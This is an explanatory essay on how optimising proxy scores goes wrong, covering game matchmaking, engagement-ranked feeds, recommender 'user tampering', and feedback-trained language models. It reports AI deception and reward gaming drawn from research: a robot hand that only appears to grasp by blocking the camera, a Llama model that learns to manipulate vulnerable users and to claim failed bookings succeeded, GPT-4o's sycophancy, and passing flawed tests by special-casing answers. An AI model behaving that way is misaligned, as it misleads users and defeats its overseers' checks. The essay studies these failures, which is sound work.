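Fair matches minimise churn only under particular conditions. If a player's risk of quitting depended only on the next result, fair matchmaking would be the best method if two players who drew were less likely to quit than a winner and a loser, and the worst if they were more likely to, because close matches might produce more draws. In the game that Chen and colleagues studied, about 20 percent of matches were draws whatever the gap in skill, so every pairing would have the same total risk if only the next result mattered. Any reduction in churn therefore had to come from differences in the players' histories.

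The researchers fitted their models to 36.9 million matches and compared the methods in a simulation. With 500 players in the pool, their method kept an average of 261.2 playing, against 259.2 for skill-based matching and 259.7 for random pairing. It kept 0.3 to 0.9 percent more players than skill-based matching in pools of 200 or more, but 1.2 percent fewer in pools of 100. The result for small pools is odd, because the simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to determine who quit. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance matters more in small pools, but 10,000 rounds should have averaged most of it out.

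They also calculate that an advantage of 0.7 percent a round would grow to 15 percent over 20 rounds. But only about 52 percent of the simulated players stayed after each round. If that rate applied to everyone, about two players in a million would be left after 20 rounds, and a 15 percent advantage would add less than one more. Keen players leave less often, so this isn't a forecast, but the 15 percent figure means little without their actual retention rates. The simulation also couldn't show whether real people would behave as the churn model predicts.

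A later study of online chess, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, estimates a larger gain of 4 to 6 percent over skill-based matching. According to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), the study drew on 5.4 million matches. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, its model accounts for how today's pairings affect who will be available to play later.

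None of this shows that EA used such a system. In EA's *Apex Legends Matchmaking Update* (2023), the shooter's matchmaking team denied it, writing that "we never build an algorithm that is directly optimizing for retention". The team tries to make the fairest matches it can in a reasonable time. But it can't measure fun, so it tracks whether players return over weeks, and it usually rejects changes that don't improve long-term retention. This process still selects for retention, though much more slowly than an algorithm would.

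Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes one of its tests on live Call of Duty players. In early 2024, Activision gave half the North American players of Modern Warfare III matches with looser limits on differences in skill. After a month, fewer players in the bottom 90% by skill were returning within two weeks, while more of the top 10% were. Most players also quit matches more often, and one-sided games became more common for everyone. *CUPID* (2024), which describes a matchmaking system for a team battle game, also reports that more players kept playing after the system gave them better-balanced matches.

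These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues, because Activision changed how much skill counted and didn't test a system that responds to winning and losing streaks. Its published account describes the effects mostly in charts, and the company was defending its own design. Activision defends fair matches largely because they keep people playing, and the same reasoning would favour unfair matches if they kept people playing more. But the company doesn't always follow the return rate. When it tightened the limits on skill, 90 percent of players quit fewer matches, but it didn't adopt the change because the best players had a worse time.

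Players also try to influence the matchmaker. Activision says that if it rated players by kills per death, they could kill their own characters to get easier opponents. EA hides its skill ratings for a similar reason.

Outside games, *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) makes the same change to what a dating platform's system maximises. A system that maximises the number of matches gives most of them to popular users, and unpopular users leave. The paper's ranking algorithm optimises directly for user retention, on the grounds that fairness isn't most platforms' ultimate goal. On data from a real platform, it retained more users than methods that maximised matches or fairness.

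### How a feed ranks its posts

A social media feed has many more options than a matchmaker. First, the system gathers candidates, such as posts by friends or videos that people with similar habits have watched. For each candidate, models predict how likely the user is to click, like, reply or share, and perhaps how long she will stay. The system then combines the predictions in a weighted sum,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

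where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight that the company gives it. The highest-scoring items go to the top. The system logs what the user does with them, and engineers train the next version of the models on those logs.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which draws on leaked documents, describes a points system of this kind with more than 10,000 variables. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some posts could score a billion or more.

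The weights can determine the order even when every prediction is correct. Suppose the system can show a user either a neighbour's guide to growing tomatoes or an argument about parking.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance she would call it worth her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato guide | 20% | 2% | 60% |
| Parking argument | 6% | 10% | 30% |

If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, the guide scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 and the argument scores 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. If the company raises the weight on replies to 5, the guide scores 0.30 and the argument scores 0.56. The argument ranks above the guide when the weight on replies is more than 1.75. The last column isn't part of the sum, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

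Retraining can then reinforce this ranking. People reply to the argument because they see it first, and the guide gets few likes because few people scroll down to it. Unless engineers correct for position, the next model trained on these responses will underestimate how much people care about tomatoes.

Interconnects' *Recommendations are a game* compares recommendation to a slow version of reinforcement learning in which a team of engineers, rather than an agent, decides on the updates. The engineers may test a new weight on some users and keep it if the company's preferred metric goes up. A series of sensible-looking tests can therefore introduce an exploit into a ranking even if no single model searched for it.

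### YouTube's minutes and Facebook's comments

YouTube has changed its measure of success at least twice. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, explains that the company at first treated a click as a strong sign that the viewer would like the video. By 2011 it had learned that people often clicked on videos they didn't watch. His example is a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps opening videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms.

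YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. It told creators that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. Views immediately dropped by 20 percent, according to Goodrow, but the company kept the change. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that YouTube later extended the change to search.

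Watch time was also an imperfect measure. Goodrow admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It isn't clear how much weight this measure has in the ranking. Fortune (2019) reported that when journalists asked about its metrics, the company wouldn't say whether it had abandoned watch time.

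Facebook made its best-known ranking change in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the news feed, announced that it would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". He presented the update as a way of bringing friends and family closer. Before the change, Facebook had ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. Staff called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

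Facebook put together the first version of its new weights for interactions such as likes and comments in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 quoted by CNN Business. CNN Business also reported that the company surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied its own data to decide the weights, so they had some connection to what people said they valued. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the change was no "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that the company had tested several versions.

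*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that in 2017 Facebook began counting emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" five times as much as a like. Warm and furious conversations both produce comments and emoji, so Facebook's measure of engagement had no obvious way to distinguish them.

About 14 months after the MSI announcement, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen on Facebook, and that "angry" was the main reaction on many pages. Nieman Lab reported the findings but cautioned that such content might have risen without help from the ranking. American politics also changed in those months, so a comparison over time can't show whether the ranking caused the rise.

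### Creators play for reach

People who make posts and videos copy exploits from one another, as players do in a game. Their score is reach, which depends on how the recommender system ranks their work. They can't read the ranking formula, but they can publish something, see how many people it reaches and try again.

By 2012, some YouTube creators were making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, and others were making theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither trick would reliably work and advised them to avoid "questionable optimization strategies". In the same announcement, it promised them much better data on watch time, which would help them make better videos but also help them test such strategies.

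In 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the effects of MSI in an email reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021). He gave the example of BuzzFeed's own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, but he was complaining about a ranking that had rewarded one of BuzzFeed's own posts.

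A recommender system can change what gets published even if no creator adapts on purpose. If the ranking gives more readers to whoever starts arguments, publishers who like arguing will grow and others will shrink or give up. After a year or two, the system has more arguments to choose from, so it will show more of them even if the ranking hasn't changed.

### Effects on feeds, satisfaction and attitudes

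Engagement-based ranking could change what people see, make them less satisfied, or change their opinions, and it could have some of these effects without the others. Researchers have tested each effect, with different results.

The clearest evidence is about what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used tweets collected in February 2023 to compare the first ten in each of 806 Twitter users' personalised feeds with the ten they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, against 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38 percent. The ranking therefore amplified hostility that was already present in the chronological feed.

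The same audit asked users to rate each tweet. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, but not the political tweets it chose. An engagement ranking can therefore satisfy people on average while serving them badly on one subject. Ratings of single tweets also can't show whether a user is glad, at the end of a month, that she used Twitter.

Attitudes are harder to change, or at least to measure. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for consenting users. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), the researchers report that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. These users saw more political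 and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their polarisation and political knowledge hadn't changed measurably.

In a companion study, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed made people warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing more of them had the opposite effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.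 Switching to the ranked feed made some of their political opinions more conservative, but didn't change their hostility towards the other party. Switching away from it had no comparable effect.

These findings are compatible. Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of content directly. X in 2023 and 2024 was also a different platform from Facebook in 2020. The Facebook results are good evidence that turning off the ranking for three months would not calm people down.

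But all these experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people, while creators kept writing for the usual ranking. The experiments couldn't detect whether MSI had made publishers like BuzzFeed produce more arguments, because those arguments would reach the chronological feed too. Vendrov and Nixon, whose essay argues that recommenders should serve users' values better, added a note to it in 2021 that the evidence of concrete harm from these systems was "quite weak and speculative". There is more evidence now, but it supports claims about what feeds contain much better than claims about the state of society.

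### When people choose what they don't want

Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what people value, because they don't always spend their time on what they value most. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this by dividing each user into an impulsive part, which psychologists call system 1, and a deliberate part, system 2. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try to steer the algorithm.

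In Shirali's version, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long to continue. If system 1 stops after each item with probability α, the user consumes 1/α items on average. The user's reward is separate from this number, so one kind of content can lead the user to consume more items on average than another but give a lower reward. A platform that counts items will then favour the content that the user values less.

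One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she lets ten songs play on average once she starts on the singer, but only four calm pieces. The service earns more from the singer, so it recommends him. Her listening history seems to confirm that this is what she wants.

She can try to change the recommendations by refusing some of the singer's songs. If she accepts them with probability f, each recommendation of him brings the service an average of 10f songs, compared with 4 for calm music, which she always accepts. The service therefore has a reason to switch to calm music only if f is below 0.4. In general, her probability of accepting the tempting content must be below α(tempting)/α(calm), which here is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Each refusal leaves her slightly worse off, because she enjoys the singer a little and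 gets nothing instead.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about later sessions of calm music. Shirali proves that users who look ahead beyond a critical horizon can train the algorithm, while the others end up serving its objective. If many other listeners really do want the singer, the service will start by assuming that she does too, and she has to do more to show that she is different.

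Shirali's model assumes that the algorithm responds perfectly to users' strategies and that users can commit to them. Few people plan their listening like this, but the model still gives a reason to doubt the common argument that people must like what they keep watching. It also suggests that some engagement measures are better than others. Session length depends mostly on impulse, while coming back next month involves more of a decision, though habit can bring people back too. EA's Apex team similarly uses retention as a sign of fun but doesn't try to make people play an extra hour a day.

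### Mistaken proxy or conflict of interest

One objection to treating engagement as a stand-in for something better is that companies wanted the engagement itself. They sell advertisements, and can sell more of them when people watch for longer. If so, the ranking did what its designers intended, and it was never meant to serve the user's goal. YouTube gains from a viewer who can't stop watching, unlike OpenAI, which gained nothing from a boat going round in circles.

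There is good evidence that an engagement metric can match what the company wants. In a 2012 announcement, YouTube said it aimed to become "the most important media in more people's lives" and that longer viewing would bring its partners more revenue. Chen and colleagues point out that their matchmaking method could maximise players' spending instead of retention. If a game arranged for players to lose so that they would buy better weapons, the measure it maximised would not be a faulty proxy for what the publisher wanted.

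Some cases do look like mistakes, however. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, so the earlier ranking had failed even by the company's own measure. Presumably those videos attracted people at first and put them off later. Goodrow adds that many advertisers avoid conspiracy theories and other "borderline" content, so each view of it costs the company money. He has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

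Vendrov and Nixon list three possible reasons why companies hadn't already built recommenders that serve users better. Such systems might not be worth much money, they might be very hard to build, or the research might benefit everyone, so that no single company wants to pay for it. They favour the last two. The objection amounts to favouring the first, and the answer probably differs from one decision to the next. A useful test is what a company does after learning that a ranking makes users worse off. If it changes the ranking, the problem was a mistaken proxy. If it keeps the ranking because it is profitable, the problem is a conflict of interest, which better measurement of what users want won't fix.

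The parking argument succeeds at getting replies, so it is an exploit only if the goal is something else, such as the user's satisfaction. It is therefore important to state whose goal is meant, especially when a company has publicly promised one thing, as Facebook did in 2018, and its metric rewards another.

### Changing what the ranking counts

The simplest remedy is to ask users whether posts are worth their time. In the example of the two posts, the company could add v times the predicted chance that the user would say yes to each post's score. With replies still weighted at 5, the guide would score 0.30 + 0.6v and the argument 0.56 + 0.3v, so the guide would rank first if v were above about 0.87. Below that, the survey would make the feed look more responsible without changing the order of these posts.

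Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. It keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. This is sensible, but the model is in effect a reward model, and like the reward models Gao and colleagues tested, it may be wrong about the unusual videos that score highest. Checks should therefore concentrate on the highest-ranked videos.

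Viewer satisfaction also leaves out effects on other people. Goodrow notes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube has human evaluators assess the quality of such videos, trains a system to copy their judgements and demotes whatever the system classes as borderline. After YouTube began doing this in 2019, American viewers spent 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company and its evaluators therefore decide what counts as borderline, which not every viewer will welcome.

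Another approach gives users better controls. Vendrov and Nixon suggest showing users each month how they divided their time between, say, politics and sport, and giving them a simple way to change the balance. They concede that almost nobody uses the detailed settings that already exist, because managing them takes too much effort. Shirali proposes a small button that would take less effort to use. Clicking it would bring the user no direct benefit, but would signal that she doesn't want more of something, even while she is consuming it. In his model, this greatly reduces how far ahead she must plan. The click has to take a little effort, since otherwise it wouldn't show how strongly she feels.

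A third group of proposals, often called bridging, favours content that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 90 percent of one political group and 10 percent of another like a post, while 45 percent of each group like a second one. If the groups are equally large, the first post has the higher average, 50 percent against 45. Ranking each post by its approval in the group that likes it less puts the second post ahead, 45 percent against 10. X uses a version of this idea for Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write under misleading posts. It shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

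Bridging makes one common exploit harder, because a creator can no longer rank highly by pleasing one side and angering the other. But it would also hold back a true post that one side dislikes, and somebody has to decide which groups count. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

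Vendrov and Nixon warn that any system that filters out anger will sometimes filter out justified anger, such as the public's anger over the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

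## When maximising the score changes the people who give it

When a learning system's reward comes from people, the system can earn more by serving them better, by misleading them about what it has done, or by changing what they want. A click or an approving judgement counts the same however the system obtained it.

### The hand in front of the camera

Human judgement once looked like a way to avoid the trouble with CoastRunners. Even if nobody can write down what good racing is, a person can watch a boat and say whether it is racing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed with DeepMind, in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of written answers. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. A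 reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the people judging it saw the scene from only one angle. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Trial and error could produce this trick without the hand having any notion of a camera or of deceiving anyone, just as it produced the boat's laps of the lagoon. The researchers solved the problem without changing the learning method. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. They could make this fix because somebody had noticed that the hand was empty, which is easier to check than, for example, whether a long piece of advice is sound.

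### How a less popular article can earn more clicks

The hand changed what its judges saw, but not what they wanted. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that recommender systems also change what users want. In a passage that zdgroff (2021) quotes in a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Russell writes that the way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. In his view, people with extreme political opinions are more predictable, so an algorithm gets more clicks by making opinions more extreme.

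A small calculation shows when this would pay. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulate a left-wing user who at first clicks on 40 percent of the left-wing articles she sees and 10 percent of the right-wing ones. Suppose that seeing a right-wing article annoys her so much that she then clicks on 75 percent of left-wing articles. A recommender has two articles to show her. Two left-wing articles bring an average of

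0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 clicks,

while a right-wing article followed by a left-wing one brings

0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85 clicks.

A system will start with the left-wing article if it counts only the next click, but with the one she probably won't open if it counts both clicks equally.

Few people would change that much after one article, but a much smaller change is enough if it lasts. Suppose that it raises her click rate from 0.40 to q for the next n left-wing articles. Starting with the right-wing article costs 0.30 clicks, so it pays if

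n(q − 0.40) > 0.30.

With one more article to come, q must be above 0.70, but with 29 more it only has to be above about 0.41, so a lasting change of just over one percentage point would make up for the lost clicks. This is why people concerned about manipulation worry most about systems that maximise engagement over a long period.

However, the calculation can't identify manipulation, because it would equally favour an introduction to chess that few people open but that gives some of them a hobby.

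### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender influences people's opinions or preferences as part of a strategy for earning more engagement later. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The system still records every click correctly, so it isn't tampering with the counter. It changes how the user, who is part of the environment, responds to the next article.

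In their simulation, an agent made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes a partisan user keener on her own side's articles, as some studies of social media users have found. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles until halfway through, and mostly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It largely gave centrists what they already preferred, since its choices couldn't polarise them.

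A much cruder program did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy although a fairly harmless one earned a similar reward. The result also suggests that a company could give up the manipulation without losing much reward, at least in this small simulation. They acknowledge that their simulation shows that an algorithm can exploit such an effect, but is much weaker evidence of how this would look on a real platform.

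Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a recommender only on immediate clicks may not stop it from changing its users. A system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, but also by changing users' interests or driving away people who are hard to predict. A learner trained only on immediate clicks has no incentive to do either of these last two things, but selecting among such learners may create one.

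In their simplest test, an agent can give up half a point now to gain one point at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never make this trade, and ordinary training nearly always produced agents that didn't. The researchers then trained many agents side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these agents learned to make the trade, because those that had been making it tended to have higher scores at selection.

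Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service in which showing a topic always increased users' interest in it, and users returned more often if they liked the top article. Selection among recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change more and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The researchers had designed the simulated users to change, so the finding is that selection increased the change. They tried moving each recommender between separate groups of users so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

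Companies also choose between versions of a recommender, and keeping those with the best monthly retention can favour versions that influence users over the long term, even if none was trained to do so.

A recommender can also exploit people's weaknesses without changing them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that chooses one video a day from 1,000. Users were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or used tricks that worked on them, such as cliffhangers. A system given both their preferences and their weaknesses got users to finish about 77 percent of its videos, compared with about 46 percent for one that always chose the video they would like best. On a scale where zero means that watching was no better than doing something else, the first system left users at about −2.4 and the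 second at about +3. These figures depend on the assumption that tricks affect viewing as strongly as preferences do but add nothing to enjoyment.

### Which changes of preference are acceptable

To prevent unwanted changes in users' preferences, a designer has to say which changes are unwanted. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting the changes before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on users' past choices, use it to simulate how the same people would respond to the new system, and compare the result with a change that they consider safe. One candidate is no change at all, but people's tastes change anyway, so the paper also considers how preferences would develop if the recommendations were random, to approximate life without a recommender.

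Let x be a list of a video's features, u the weight that the user gives each feature after using the recommender, and u′ the weight she would have given it otherwise. The value of the video to her is the sum of features times weights, written x·u. The measure adds up

x·u − x·u′

over everything she chooses. If she has come to value a video at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.5 without the recommender's influence, that video adds 0.4. A high total means that the system pleases the person it has produced much more than it would have pleased the person she would otherwise have become.

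In simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the long-term system was 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40 percent worse than a system trained with a penalty for such changes. The measure also counts welcome changes against a recommender. Under it, someone who discovers opera through a recommendation, and would never have done so through random ones, looks much like a victim of manipulation.

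### What is known about deployed recommenders

None of these simulations shows that a real platform has learned to change its users to get more clicks later. Experiments on X have found that reordering a feed can shift political feelings and opinions, but a ranking system can have this effect without having learned to produce it. One contributor to zdgroff's thread offered a simpler explanation of the facts Russell describes. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises immediate clicks shows it to them, and some become more extreme as a result. zdgroff added that any gain from making people more predictable would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like.

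The same contributor suggested that researchers test an algorithm by offering it a choice between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to, but that makes the people who do click more polarised. A system that maximised only the next click would choose the first item.

Companies can train recommender systems for long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning for recommendation and improved results on real platforms. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell blamed click-maximising algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, and that claim goes far beyond the evidence.

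### Language models and the thumbs-up button

Chatbot users can rate answers by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings cost the company nothing and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a company trains a language model on them.

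The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
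|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Supporting what the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking tickets and tables | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | Say that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the likely harm |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

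The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely behaved this way except in some of the advice conversations. In one example, a user said he was thinking of skipping a drug he needed after an organ transplant, and the trained model encouraged him to give himself a break.

At first, the researchers assumed that every simulated user would reward such answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so the researchers then made only 2 percent of the users open to manipulation. The model saw a short history of each user, with clues to the user's character. It learned to manipulate the vulnerable users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. When a man described as independent wrote that he kept shouting at his staff and his wife, the model advised him to look for the causes of his anger. It told a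 man described as gullible, who sent the same message, that his staff and family were to blame.

An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that a harmful answer raises approval among vulnerable users from 40 to 90 percent and lowers it among the others from 80 to 20 percent. A model that gave everyone the harmful answer would lose nearly 58 points of average approval. A model that gave it only to the vulnerable 2 percent would gain

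0.02 × 50 = 1 point.

The gain is small, but nobody else's ratings fall to offset it. The company would see average satisfaction rise slightly.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The other used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but sometimes it led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. After the booking tool failed, it told a film fan that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first.

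Standard tests were also poor at detecting the damage. Models that had learned to manipulate often scored no worse than before on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models' scores didn't differ from the original model's. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The study's users were simulated. They followed instructions the researchers had written, and the clues to their character may have been easier to read than those in real conversations. In further experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the model could still learn to target them from subtler clues, though they were sometimes harder to identify. Williams and colleagues argue that their result requires only a few real people who reward bad answers, which is plausible. They also note that the best-known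 cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, though this doesn't show that the training was the cause.

The manipulation didn't depend on long-term planning either. Training the model on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't make it much more harmful than training on one or two. A system trained on immediate approval can therefore mislead people even if it isn't rewarded for changing how they respond later.

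### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

A few months after that study appeared, OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

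The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

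The case suggests that the problem Williams and colleagues found with simulated users also occurs with real ones, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish results that would separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

Later measurements show that sycophancy has decreased but persists. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did.

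Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that trained its model on these ratings would therefore make it more sycophantic.

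### Value capture

A score can change people even when no algorithm is learning how to influence them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one form of this value capture (*Value Capture*, 2024). It occurs when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually in numbers, and the simpler version takes over their decisions. For example, someone starts wearing a step counter for her health and ends up caring about the steps.

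People talk to each other for many reasons, such as to make friends, understand something or comfort someone. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that Twitter scores them all the same way, in likes, retweets and followers. A like records a reader's immediate approval, but not that a post puzzled her for a week and then changed her mind. A user who starts aiming for likes will write different posts, and she may eventually judge her old posts by their likes too.

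Games also offer simple goals, and Nguyen thinks this is a large part of their appeal. For an hour or two, a player knows exactly what she is trying to do and how well she is doing it. She can give up the goal when the game ends. A conversation on Twitter has no such end, and people already had their own reasons for conversation before anyone scored it.

In user tampering, an algorithm adjusts its recommendations because of how people respond, whereas in value capture, people adjust to a scoring rule that can stay fixed for years. If a platform replaced its ranked feed with a chronological one but still displayed likes, no ranking algorithm would be learning from its users, but the likes could still capture their values. If it instead hid the likes and kept the ranking, the algorithm would still learn from users, but the likes could no longer capture their values. Most platforms have both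 ranking and visible likes, and the effects can reinforce each other. Writers who have come to care about likes produce posts that attract them, and the ranking algorithm then learns to promote those posts.

The game designer Jane McGonigal argues in *Reality Is Broken* (2011) that clear goals and quick feedback can make ordinary life more satisfying. One of her examples is Chore Wars, a game that awards points for housework. A couple who compete for points still get the bathroom clean, and may enjoy cleaning it more. On this view, a score helps people do what they already wanted to do but kept putting off.

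Another reply is that people often choose their scores. Nobody has to wear a step counter, and an adult can reasonably decide that 10,000 steps a day is a good enough idea of health, because a rough target she follows may do her more good than a subtle one she ignores. She might even welcome a change in her motives, as people do when they join a running club hoping to become the sort of person who runs.

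Nguyen accepts that simple measures can motivate people. He objects that somebody else designed the measure for many users, so it is unlikely to fit any one person's life well, and that a person whose values it has captured stops adjusting it. This objection is strong only when the person can no longer question the score or put it aside. If the woman with the step counter injures her knee, the device harms her only if she goes out to finish her 10,000 steps instead of resting.

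## Language models that exploit tests and graders

Companies train language models partly on tasks that a program can mark, mostly in mathematics and coding, because this avoids the errors of a reward model and the sycophancy that comes from training on people's approval. But the program checks only what its tests cover, so a model can earn the reward by passing the tests without solving the task.

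### How a wrong program gets the reward

This kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out a series of steps before they answer. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times. A program gives each attempt a score r, and the algorithm compares that score with the scores of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely in future, and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

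Suppose the task is to write a program that squares whole numbers. The tests require an output of 4 for 2, 9 for 3 and, by mistake, 15 for 4. A correct program returns 16 for 4 and fails that test. To pass all three tests, a program must return the wrong answer for 4, for example by treating it as a special case and squaring every other number.

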